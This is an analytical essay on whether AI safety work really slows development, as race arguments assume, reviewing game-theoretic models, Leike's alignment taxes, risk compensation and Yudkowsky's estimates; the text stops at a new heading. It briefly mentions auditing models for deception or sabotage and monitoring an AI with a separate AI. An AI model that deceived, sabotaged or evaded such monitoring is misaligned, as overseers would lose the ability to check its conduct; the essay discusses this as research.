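# The assumed tradeoff between safety and speed in AI race arguments

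## The race argument and the claim that safety costs speed

According to the race argument, developers competing to be first in artificial intelligence (AI) will each spend less on safety than all of them would prefer. Researchers have used the argument since at least 2013 to explain how companies or states could end up releasing AI systems more dangerous than any of them wanted, and it often comes up in debates about regulation and agreements between developers. One step of the argument, the tradeoff premise, is that more safety work means slower progress or a weaker product.

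### The steps of the argument

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early mathematical version, in which teams get ahead by skimping on precautions. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave a fuller version in plain words. All three worked at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Their reasoning has five steps:

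1. Several developers are working on a similar kind of AI system, and coming first is worth more to each of them than coming second.
2. Safety work takes time, money and people that would bring the system sooner, or make it better, if the developer spent them elsewhere. This is the tradeoff premise.
3. A developer that cuts its safety work therefore improves its expected place in the race and worsens everybody else's.
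4. The other developers see this happen, or expect it, and cut their own safety work to win their places back.
5. The developers finish in roughly the order they would have finished in if all of them had been careful, but with riskier systems.

Economists call this a collective action problem: everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Askell and colleagues argue that it can arise even where customers, courts and regulators already reward some safety, because a race raises the value of speed. The argument has changed little since. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), companies end up investing less in safety than they would like while holding similar relative positions. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarizes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn.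 In their model, as more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety.

Most of the dispute has been about whether being first is worth so much. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, because a later company can use the leader's research and wait until the market and the rules are clearer. They therefore present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, in which whoever is first has at least a moderate advantage. Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), which is about the rivalry between the United States and China. They argue that AI has no finish line and that leads do not last. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with a comparable model four months later.

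Arbel and Tokson still accept the tradeoff, writing that "speed is incompatible with caution". Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, whom they quote in order to criticise, holds that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment between AI and people. He wants the race and they do not, but all three assume that racing means giving up caution.

The race argument depends on the premise that safety work slows development. If that premise were false, a developer that cut its safety work would not move faster, and its rivals would have no lead to respond to.

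### What counts as safety work, and what counts as speed

Safety work is effort that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm, and it covers very different activities. Askell and colleagues list testing a system during development, studying its likely effects on society before release, abandoning projects that fall short of a high standard, and delaying release until the developer has established that the system poses no danger to the public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on the safeguards against misuse and how developers test them, how carefully they train a model, how well they can examine its inner workings, and whether they will withhold it when something looks wrong. Restricted release, in which only some customers get the system or its strongest abilities, is an option between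 full release and delay.

These activities affect developers in different ways. Waiting delays a release by definition, so for anyone who has delay in mind, the premise that safety slows release needs no evidence. A few more weeks of training might make a model worse at its job, leave it unchanged, or improve it. Testing takes staff and time, but it also finds faults that customers would otherwise have found. Askell and colleagues add drawbacks that have little to do with release dates. A self-driving car with a speed limit built in for safety is slower, and a company that refuses to build a certain kind of facial recognition system loses the sales.

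"Speed" also has several meanings. It can mean the pace of research (how quickly a developer's best systems improve) or the release date of a particular product. People often use it loosely for product quality too, since a better product also puts a developer ahead. If a company spends two months testing a finished model, the release slips by two months. But the pace of research may not change at all if the researchers are already training the successor, and the product's quality may improve. If the company instead adds a filter that sometimes blocks harmless requests, the release date stays the same but the product gets worse. Showing that testing delays releases is therefore not enough to show that it slows the field.

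In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the pace at which models gain capabilities, so that companies would have time to align and safeguard them. He said explicitly that this did not mean halting training. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had made similar distinctions between AI systems' performance, cost and date competitiveness. Cost is worth treating separately because a careful system might perform as well as its rivals and be released on the same day, but still cost more to build or run.

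### Leike's three alignment taxes

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. The alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one. In an entry on the research website Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning it loses all performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. They expect the actual tax to fall in between. They credit the researcher Paul Christiano with two ways of dealing with the tax, persuading developers to accept it or finding methods that lower it.

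Jan Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, split the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post he wrote while at OpenAI.

An aligned model has a performance tax on a capability if its score, Z′, is lower than the unaligned model's score, Z. Developers had usually measured this tax as a drop on standard tests. Leike proposed a measure that is easier to turn into money, which is how much more computing the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to get from Z′ back up to Z. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%.

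His simplest example is "best-of-2", in which the aligned model answers every question twice and keeps the better answer. If that restores the old performance, each answer takes two runs instead of one, and the tax is 100%. His other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, which he puts at 4 × 10% = 40%. Counted the way he counts best-of-2, the tax would be 30%, because only three of the four runs are extra. The 40% figure is right if the four runs are in addition to a first attempt that fell short. Either way, the method turns a loss of quality into a price that a customer could compare with a rival's. Extra runs can make up for a small loss of accuracy, but they don't help much when the developer has trained the model to refuse the request.

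A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model: researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who judge its answers. Leike's example is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on people's judgments of its answers. He roughly guessed that developing it cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so the same effort would be a tenth as large a share of the cost of a model ten times as expensive, though Leike thought developers would in practice put more effort into aligning larger models.

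A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a raw model and having one aligned well enough to release. Aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months. By the time of the post, Leike estimated that it would take three months to get "a pretty good model" by reusing code and data. He warned against extrapolating that improvement, because more capable models will eventually need different techniques, which developers will have to build first.

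The performance tax corresponds closely to one meaning of speed, the quality of the product, and the time-to-deployment tax to another, its release date. The development tax affects the pace of research because it takes researchers and computing that could have gone into the next model.

In Leike's account, the tax would exist even without competition. A monopolist would dislike it too, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and delays mean lost sales. Competition makes the tax harder to bear. Because customers can switch easily between language models, he thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. He pointed to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he noted that the products differed in other ways too. Where a system does not compete in a market, a huge tax may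 be tolerable. For example, if AI systems did the alignment research for a new model at a pre-tax cost of 1% of the model's budget, a 1,000% tax would raise that cost to only 11%.

The alignment tax can also be negative, meaning that alignment work makes a system more capable or useful than it would otherwise have been. Leike mentions tests on which models scored higher after alignment training than before.

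### The total claim, the marginal claim and pure cost

"Safety work slows a developer down" can mean two things. The total claim is that a developer would be faster if it did no safety work. The marginal claim is that a developer would be slower if it did slightly more safety work than it does now.

A courier with one delivery van loses a day on the road each time the van is serviced. But a courier who has it serviced twice a year delivers more parcels than one who never does, because a van that is never serviced breaks down. The total claim is therefore false for servicing. The marginal claim may well be true, because a third service would take another day and prevent hardly any breakdowns.

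Let v(s) be a developer's speed when it spends s of a fixed budget on safety. The total claim is that v(s) < v(0). The marginal claim is that v′(s) < 0, so speed falls if s rises a little. If speed first rises and then falls as s increases, the marginal claim is true and the total claim false for some values of s.

Askell and colleagues make the marginal claim in a footnote. They assume that safety efforts contribute less to speed than the other things a company could spend on, "not that they contribute nothing to development speed". They also assume that the company has already cut anything with an even worse return.

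Competition can push developers to cut safety work if the next unit of it would slow them down, since that is the unit they consider when setting a budget. How far they cut depends on whether all safety work slows development. If it doesn't, there is some level below which further cuts would slow the developer down, and competition for speed alone gives it no reason to go lower. If every unit slows development, there is no such level, and only the developer's own fear of accidents, courts or regulators stops the cutting. The worst case that Askell and colleagues describe also has no such level, and companies cut until winning is barely worth it even for the winner.

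A pure cost is spending that makes a product safer but gives its maker nothing in sales, quality or speed. Safety work can slow a developer down without being a pure cost, because customers may pay for it. Drawing on the economics of product safety, Askell and colleagues say that markets reward safe products through higher prices, a better reputation and fewer lawsuits, provided that buyers can tell which products are safe. They doubt that buyers of AI systems can, and they point out that much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the system. A safeguard comes close to a pure cost if it protects only people who aren't customers, no customer notices it, and no court would punish its absence.

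### Why the premise matters

If safety work helped AI companies compete, competition would encourage it. Neglecting safety would be a business mistake, because the company would fall behind, and better information could correct it. But if safety work slows companies down, information is not enough, and the usual remedies are rules that bind everyone or agreements to slow down together.

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His example is Petri, an automated auditor that tries to draw out deception or sabotage from a model in realistic conversations, while another model scores the results. He reports that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 as capabilities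 rose, with improvements at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not at xAI. The scores fell while these companies were competing, but that does not show that competition caused the fall, and Rinehart sees no guarantee that the improvement will continue.

*Don't rely on a race to the top* argues more narrowly that competition fixes the problems that upset customers, such as an unreliable or untrustworthy model. Competition creates no pressure to fix dangers that customers don't encounter.

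Amodei wants companies to compete on safety, and tells new recruits to let the firms they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. But he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He argues that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without losing commercial advantage, which implies that a company slowing down alone would lose some.

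The premise can also do harm if it is false, because a developer convinced that testing will make it lose the lead will test less. Arbel and Tokson suspect that talk of a race also gives companies "a convenient alibi" for putting safety second.

It matters where the premise that safety costs speed comes from. It may be a generalisation from other industries, such as cars and aviation, in which people have described safety as a pure cost. In that case it depends on whether the description was right and on how much AI resembles those industries. It may be an argument about scarce resources, which doesn't depend on evidence from any industry. The University of Chicago summary says that resources spent on moving faster cannot go into making systems safer, and *Information Hazards in AI Races* calls the tradeoff between safety and performance "inherent" because each competitor divides its resources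 between the two. This argument applies to any two uses of one budget, and it leaves open how large the cost is. Or the premise may be a finding about AI, which would require comparing systems or developers that did more safety work with others that did less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that competition does not invariably reduce safety, and that its effects on testing or on the timing of a release "need to be established within the setting being assessed".

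## How theoretical arguments arrive at the tradeoff

Most formal models of AI races assume the tradeoff between safety and speed and derive its consequences. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines what states know about each other when they race to field a dangerous military technology, and it assumes that each state chooses between a safer technology and a better place in the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asserts in one sentence that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could match people at most kinds of mental work) "without regard for its safety is faster and easier", citing an unpublished paper from 2022.

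When modellers assume a tradeoff between safety and speed, their results can't be evidence for it. But they formulate the assumption in different ways, and some versions are much easier to believe than others. A few writers have also tried to argue for the tradeoff.

### Safety subtracted from capability

Armstrong and colleagues model the tradeoff in its simplest form. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while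 a team with an enmity of 1 minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know how capable each other is, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues show that the leader will choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the second team could win by choosing anything below 0.1, which would more than make up for its capability deficit of 0.2. At just under 0.1, its AI would have almost a 10% chance of success, which is better than losing, since losing is worth nothing at this enmity. The leader would therefore lose by choosing 0.3. If the leader chooses 0.2, the second team would need a safety level below zero to win, which is impossible. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4 and still win. The second team could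 undercut it with a safety level of just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of just under 0.2, but letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to. The chance of disaster is then 60%. If both teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the enmity is 1, the average lead is a third and the average chance of disaster is two-thirds.

In this model, safety never helps a team win. Each unit of safety lowers the team's score by one point, starting with the first, so the marginal claim and the total claim both hold at every level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues don't defend this assumption, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on their model, argues that higher safety requires technical standards that are costly to implement and therefore slow a firm down.

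Armstrong and colleagues let the strength of the tradeoff vary. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ, while skipping all precautions is always worth one point. If μ is large, teams differ a lot in capability and gain comparatively little by skimping on precautions. For example, if two teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about anybody's capability, including their own, they both choose complete safety once μ reaches 2. When μ is close to zero, all the teams are about equally capable and take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little return.

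Suppose each unit of safety lowered a team's score by k points instead of one. The reasoning about undercutting then gives the leader a safety level equal to the lead divided by the product of k and the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. At k = 0.2 or below, the leader is completely safe. The 80% chance of disaster in the first example therefore depends on the assumed value of k as much as on the competition.

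### Safe teams that move more slowly

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that precautions both reduce a safe team's payoff and slow it down. A safe team moves at speed 1 and an unsafe team at a higher speed, u. If the race takes 100 steps and u is 1.5, the safe team needs 100 rounds to finish and the unsafe team about 67. The paper's justification is that complying with precautions and getting ethical approval takes time and effort. The unsafe team's disadvantage is a probability, p, of a setback that wipes out everything it has gained.

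Han and colleagues then let teams copy whichever behaviour has been paying better. They look first at short races, in which the prize for finishing is far larger than anything a team earns along the way. There the teams are better off as a group if all of them are safe, provided that p is above 1 − 1/u. But they only settle on being safe if p is above 1 − 1/(3u). For u = 1.5, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them, the teams would all do better by being careful and end up careless anyway. Below 33% they do better by being careless, because finishing sooner is worth the risk. (Welfare here means the teams' average payoff.)

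The problem persists as the safe teams' handicap shrinks. If u is 1.01, so that carelessness makes a team 1% faster, the thresholds are about 1% and 67%, and the range in which the race goes wrong is wider than before. The fastest team takes the whole prize while equally fast teams share it, so a team that gains 1% in speed over an equally matched rival doubles its winnings.

That is very different from the result for k, where a small tradeoff led to a lot of safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can give up some of its lead to be safer, whereas Han and colleagues' teams differ only in their precautions, so any handicap decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. If rivals are close and the winner takes nearly everything, then, the race argument needs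 only a small tradeoff, but it does need one. If safe teams were 1% faster, the same logic would make every team safe.

In each round of Han and colleagues' model, a team either takes the precautions or ignores them. The model can't represent a team that works faster because it does some safety work, such as testing that catches faults early.

### Safety as a share of a budget

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) derive the tradeoff from limited resources. Firms in their model divide these resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. This version of the tradeoff does not depend on safety work making AI systems worse.

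The tradeoff in this model holds for a given budget, and budgets can grow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, while the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms there are. Up to a critical number, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI. Beyond that number, they race even though they expect to lose, and the effect of extra resources on risk reverses. Dziuda told the University of Chicago that governments might do best to limit the number of competitors and then support them, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capability. A firm could therefore become both faster and safer from one year to the next, although at any moment it could go faster by being less safe.

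In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), developers buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. The amount they buy isn't fixed, so the price of computing affects how much they have of each.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a third use of computing power, serving customers. In the baseline, a lab puts 50% of its computing into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The lab could raise safety research to 25% by cutting the customers' share to 25%, which would lose it sales but wouldn't delay the next level of capability. If it took the extra 20 percentage points from capability research instead, Gan's formula for arrival dates gives a delay of about three months, from 18 months to 21. The delay is fairly short because Gan assumes that labs keep acquiring chips, and that doubling the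 computing spent on research less than doubles the pace of research. These numbers describe a scenario, and Gan says they aren't estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the actual risk.

Gan's model keeps labs' safety effort fixed, so they don't cut safety research when they race. Racing is still dangerous because safety knowledge builds up month by month, and half of the baseline learning needs no computing of its own, so a lab that moves quickly reaches each level of capability knowing less about safety. In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe during a race is 75%. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing on safety lowers it only to about 54%, while a common limit on the pace of research lowers it to about 4%.

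In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can increase safety only by waiting. Each chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (the maximum). The safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate that neither firm can change. Once the more advanced firm is above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In one version of the model, constant racing remains a possible outcome even when the safe level rises almost as fast as the firms can develop.

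That is a reasonable way to model safety research outside the firms, or the time governments need to prepare. It doesn't address whether developers' own safety work, such as training and testing, slows them down.

### The argument from opportunity cost

Askell and colleagues argue that safety work slows development because it uses resources that could have gone into building the system sooner. They add that the safer a company wants its product to be, the more limits it faces on what it can build.

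A company gains speed by cutting safety work only when the freed resources would add more speed elsewhere. Suppose a month of an engineer's time brings a release forward by two days if spent on testing, which catches faults early, and by five days if spent on training code. Moving the engineer from testing to training code gains three days, even though the testing was also speeding up the project. Askell and colleagues therefore need to assume only that safety work adds less speed than other work does.

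There is good reason to think this assumption usually holds at the margin. A company that cared only about speed would still do some testing, and it would keep moving engineers into testing until another month of that work saved as many days as a month of any other work. At that point, slightly more or less testing would make no difference to its speed. A company that also has other reasons to care about safety, such as lawsuits, worried customers or ethical concerns, will do more safety work than that, so adding still more would slow it down.

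So any company that understands its business and cares about safety for any reason besides speed will find the marginal claim true. This is probably the best argument for the premise, but it has no bearing on the total claim.

The tradeoff also depends on three conditions that may not hold. The first, which Askell and colleagues state explicitly, is that a company can easily substitute one kind of work for another. An expert in biological weapons who tests whether a model would help to make one probably can't improve its training code, so dismissing that expert frees only a salary. Second, companies have to know what their safety work does for them. A company that underestimates how much time its testing saves may do too little of it, in which case more testing would speed it up. Third, the total budget has to stay the same when a company cuts safety work. If some researchers will only work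 for a careful company, the cut loses their other work too.

### Safety as what performance leaves over

A common objection to the race argument is that competition often rewards safety. Parents pay more for safer baby products, for instance, and some car makers advertise their cars' safety, although how much car buyers will pay for it is disputed. On this view, competition harms safety mainly when the danger is to third parties.

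Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, has answered this objection by narrowing what "safety" means. He is concerned with the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than that of a customer choosing between products. He accepts that competition will encourage safety wherever safety is an important part of winning. Since a developer's own safety is hard to separate from its performance, he proposes to use the word only for residual safety, the part that isn't an input to performance. As competition gets more intense, some developers drop out, and the rest put more into winning and less into everything else, including residual safety. Dafoe thinks this can happen even if the risk falls only on the developer, because someone may rationally accept more danger to themselves to keep up.

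Dafoe's definition answers the objection, because a safety feature that customers will pay for falls outside the race argument. But it also makes the premise nearly true by definition, since work that uses resources and adds nothing to performance must leave fewer resources for performance, as long as those resources have another use. For example, a developer might adopt preference training as a safety measure and then find that it makes models more useful. Under Dafoe's definition, it would then no longer count as safety, so the finding would not count against the premise. The same would be true of any similar discovery.

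How large residual safety is remains a factual question, as does whether it includes the precautions against the worst harms. If it consisted of a few minor precautions, the race argument would be correct but would hardly matter. Residual safety is probably larger for harms to people who never buy the product. It is also a factual question whether a developer that skimps on residual safety can turn the savings into performance. Dafoe says his argument applies only where some such exchange is possible.

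To test the premise, researchers would have to fix the categories before seeing the results. They could list safety measures, choose a performance metric, and compare models or projects with the same budget, with and without each safety measure. The choice of metric matters because testing for rare failures, for example, might not improve a model's scores but might greatly increase its sales to banks. Safety measures that lowered performance, or left it unchanged at some expense, would make up the residual. The premise would be wrong, or at least unimportant, if little in the residual protected against serious harm.

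Dafoe measures competitive pressure by how much a little more investment in winning raises the chance of winning. The pressure is low if the outcome is mostly luck, or if a developer is so far ahead or behind that extra effort changes nothing, and it can be high when developers are close. His account therefore also predicts that when a rival catches up, developers will cut the residual measures and keep the measures that improve their products. If they cut neither, or cut both equally, something in the account is wrong.

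### More of the goal, less safely

David Johnston argues in *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, there is another agent that achieves more of it unsafely. If so, the wish to achieve things would always push people towards unsafe AI. He recommends doing more research on when AI experiments become unsafe and convincing the people who run them that the tradeoff exists.

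Johnston doesn't claim to have proved that the tradeoff exists. In a footnote, he says he thinks someone could probably define "goal", "agent", "safely" and the other terms precisely, in a way that fits most of their ordinary uses and makes the claim true. When a reader pointed out the link to the alignment tax, he replied that he would have spent more time defending the tradeoff if people didn't already find it plausible.

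Part of the claim is close to a mathematical fact. Safe agents are a subset of all possible agents, so the best possible agent must be at least as good at a goal as the best safe one. But it isn't strictly better for every goal. If the goal is to prove a particular theorem or never to lose at noughts and crosses, a safe agent can achieve it completely, so an unsafe agent can't do better. If the goal is to deliver as many passengers as possible unhurt, many unsafe methods also work less well. Johnston's "almost any" allows for exceptions, and the claim is more convincing for open-ended goals such as making money, where an agent willing to break rules has more options.

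The bigger difficulty is that Johnston's claim is about which agents could exist, while the race argument is about which agents developers can build. Almost any safe route down a mountain has a quicker, more dangerous alternative, but most dangerous routes aren't quicker, and a hiker who leaves the map at home to save weight is unlikely to find one that is. Similarly, an unsafe agent that outperforms a given safe one may exist, but a developer who cuts safety work might instead get an agent that is both less safe and less useful. Johnston's claim would support the race argument if cutting safety work reliably led developers to the better-performing unsafe agents, but he doesn't argue that it does.

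One commenter on the post objected that it misses the hardest part of the problem. The commenter thought there is probably a level of capability below which every agent is essentially safe and above which more and more agents are unsafe, and guessed that this level isn't far above an average human. This doesn't contradict Johnston, because above the threshold there could still be an unsafe agent that achieves more. But it would mean that developers working well below the threshold could improve their systems without giving up any safety, and that their experience would be a poor guide to what happens above it.

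### An illustration in which some safety work helps

Scarcity supports the marginal claim, but it doesn't show that a developer with no safety work at all would be the fastest. For a made-up example where it wouldn't be, let x be the share of a developer's effort that goes to safety, and suppose that its speed is 1 + x − 2.5x². The first safety work increases speed, perhaps because it catches faults before they spread, but the slowdown from taking effort away from other work grows as x rises.

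| Share of effort on safety (x) | Speed | Would a little more safety work slow the developer? | Is it slower than with no safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | No | – |
| 0.1 | 1.075 | No | No |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | Yes, from here on | No |
| 0.3 | 1.075 | Yes | No |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | Yes | No, the same |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |

The marginal claim is true at safety levels above 0.2, and the total claim is also true above 0.4. A developer that cares only about speed will choose 0.2. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two equally capable teams end up with no safety. If the score followed this curve instead, they would stop at 0.2.

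Whether that is good enough depends on how much safety the technology needs. If 0.15 is adequate, competition alone produces more than enough and there is no race problem. If the technology needs 0.3, a developer that meets that level has a speed of 1.075, about 2% below a careless rival's 1.1. Modest pressure from customers or courts might make up the difference, but in a race as decisive as Han and colleagues' short ones, even a 2% gap would be enough to lose.

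If adequate safety takes 0.6 of a developer's effort, the problem is as serious as proponents of the race argument claim. A project that takes 12 months at a speed of 1 would take the fastest developer about 11 months and the adequately safe one about 17. No developer could be adequately safe alone and stay competitive, even though the first fifth of effort spent on safety makes every developer faster. Finding that some safety work improves AI systems therefore wouldn't by itself refute the race argument.

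The required level may also rise over time. If the commenter on Johnston's post is right about a threshold, 0.15 might be plenty for today's systems and far too little for later ones. Competition and safety could then go together for years, until developers reached the steep part of the curve just as the stakes became highest.

On this curve, a developer that mistakenly cut its safety work to zero would be less safe and about 9% slower than it could have been.

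### Risk compensation

It seems natural to try to reduce how much speed developers must give up for safety. This works in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where halving the speed given up per unit of safety doubled the leader's safety level. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Dafoe, reaches a less reassuring result for states that must decide whether to deploy a new technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks.

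They find that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, efforts to make those technologies safer have less effect than expected, or even increase the danger. This is due to risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. A better-protected driver may drive faster, and a state that was afraid to use a weapon may use it once it is more reliable.

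An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen with an AI developer. Suppose a finished system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if released, and the developer values a successful release at 10 and a disaster at −40. The expected value of releasing it is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the developer doesn't release it, and the system poses no risk to the public. Researchers then find a technique that cuts the chance of disaster to 10%. The expected value becomes 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so the developer releases the system. Making the technology safer has therefore raised the public's risk from zero to 10%.

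The result depends on the developer holding back without the technique. If a successful release had been worth 50, the developer would have released the system even with a 30% chance of disaster, and the technique would have cut the public's risk from 30% to 10%. Safety research therefore reduces risk most reliably when developers are already going as fast as they can, and it can backfire when fear of an accident holds them back.

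Rivalry affects how much states hold back, and so whether a smaller lead makes a race more dangerous. In the two-team case of Armstrong and colleagues' simpler model, a smaller lead always means more danger, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that this can reverse. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, that state won't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so catching up raises the risk. If the rivals are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close, it will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

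Risk compensation complicates both sides of the argument about the premise. In the example, safety work made the developer faster because it led the developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back. The tradeoff premise was therefore false, but the public's risk still rose. The public may also benefit from the system, so this outcome isn't necessarily bad, but it is bad if most of the harm falls on people whose losses the developer ignores. If the same disaster caused everyone else a further loss of 160, the release would be a mistake overall (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11), but the developer would still release the system.

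## Which industries race arguments cite, and for what

The theoretical arguments for the tradeoff premise don't depend on evidence from other industries. But people who write about AI races mention car makers, aircraft makers and rocket engineers often enough that they may believe safety slows AI companies down because they believe it only held back companies like Ford and Boeing. One way to test this is to look at which industries they cite and what they use them for.

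A comparison with another industry can support three claims that are easy to confuse: that making something safe takes technical effort, that cutting corners puts a company ahead, and that managers cut corners. Technical effort supports the premise only if a competitor can skip it and still have something to sell. Evidence that cutting corners puts a company ahead supports the premise more directly. Evidence that managers cut corners is weaker, because it shows only that they expected to save time or money, and they may have been wrong.

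### Yudkowsky's two projects

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated how much longer a careful AI project would take than a reckless one. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can, but is careful enough to keep its chance of building an aligned AI above 25%. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. For example, if the reckless project takes two years, the careful one needs at least three, and if the reckless project takes ten, the careful one needs at least twelve.

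He was writing for people who already accepted that a very intelligent system won't automatically have good goals, but doubted that giving it good goals would take much longer.

Yudkowsky's claim is a version of the total claim because he compares a careful project with one that takes no care at all. It could be true even if some safety work speeds a project up. For example, on the invented speed curve 1 + x − 2.5x², where x is the share of effort spent on safety, speed rises at first, but a project that had to spend about 62% of its effort on safety would take 50% longer than one that spent none.

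He argued for the number from both the "outside view", based on how similar projects have gone, and the "inside view", based on the steps of the project itself.

For the outside view, Yudkowsky wrote that 50% more development time is normal, to the best of his knowledge, whenever engineers make strong rather than minimal demands on safety of any kind. He thought the same of several related demands, such as working the first time in conditions nobody can test in advance, or avoiding a single catastrophic failure. His examples include:

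- space probes, which need extraordinary checking because nobody can correct them after launch;
- rockets, where he says most of the cost goes into preventing explosions;
- some software at NASA, the US space agency, which was almost free of bugs but cost 100 times as much per line of code;
- OpenBSD, a secure operating system, whose developers kept its code smaller than that of larger Linux projects and probably spent far more than 50% extra time on each function;
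- hospital equipment, which he thinks probably costs over 50% more to make safe, even without the bureaucracy;
- nuclear power plants, which are harder to build than coal plants if they are usually not to melt down.

He gave no source for any of these and marked several as guesses. They also vary in how well they fit a race. A company couldn't compete by saving money on rockets that explode, because a rocket that explodes doesn't deliver its satellite. OpenBSD fits better, because people use operating systems whose developers checked them less thoroughly. The nuclear example compares two different technologies, but the relevant comparison is between a carefully built nuclear plant and a carelessly built one. The examples support the claim that safety takes technical effort, but most of them don't show that a competitor would gain by skipping that effort.

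For the inside view, Yudkowsky started from the fact that people have often built things that worked without fully understanding them, but usually by making them much stronger than necessary. He argued that AI developers can't count on knowing in advance which part of their system will turn out to be its O-rings, the rubber seals that failed in one of the space shuttle's boosters, so they have to strengthen all of it. He then listed work that a careful project might have to do and a reckless one could skip:

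- build tools for monitoring the system, perhaps including a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first one;
- allow the system to improve itself only in small parts that are relatively safe, and write by hand what a reckless project would get from further self-improvement;
- avoid very large neural networks in the parts that programmers have to be able to understand;
- keep the work off rented cloud computers;
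- have people approve every major action, which limits how fast the system can work;
- question the AI at length about the consequences of its plans before deploying it;
- stop and investigate when something strange happens, instead of trying patches until the system runs again.

This list doesn't depend on comparisons with rockets or hospitals, so without them there would still be a reason to expect a careful project to take longer. But the list doesn't imply any particular number. Yudkowsky's 50% comes from the outside view and from his experience of how people plan. He asks whether a project manager would believe that a feature affecting every part of a program, built to a high standard of reliability, would add only 10% to the time needed to build the program without it and with all the corners cut. He also recalls an experiment in which students' average-case forecasts were indistinguishable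 from their best-case forecasts, and the actual results were usually slightly worse than their worst-case forecasts. Those are comparisons too, so without any comparisons he could claim only that a careful project would take longer by an unknown amount.

The inside view also has two weaknesses. First, Yudkowsky counted the time each precaution takes without considering whether it would save time later, although finding the cause of a strange result may be quicker than patching it ten times. Second, his list depends on a particular way of building AI. Today's chatbots are very large neural networks, so a developer who follows his advice about them would have to give up the leading method. Yudkowsky might say that this proves his point, but someone who thinks the current method can be made safe would leave that advice off the list and expect a shorter delay.

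### Companies that cut corners

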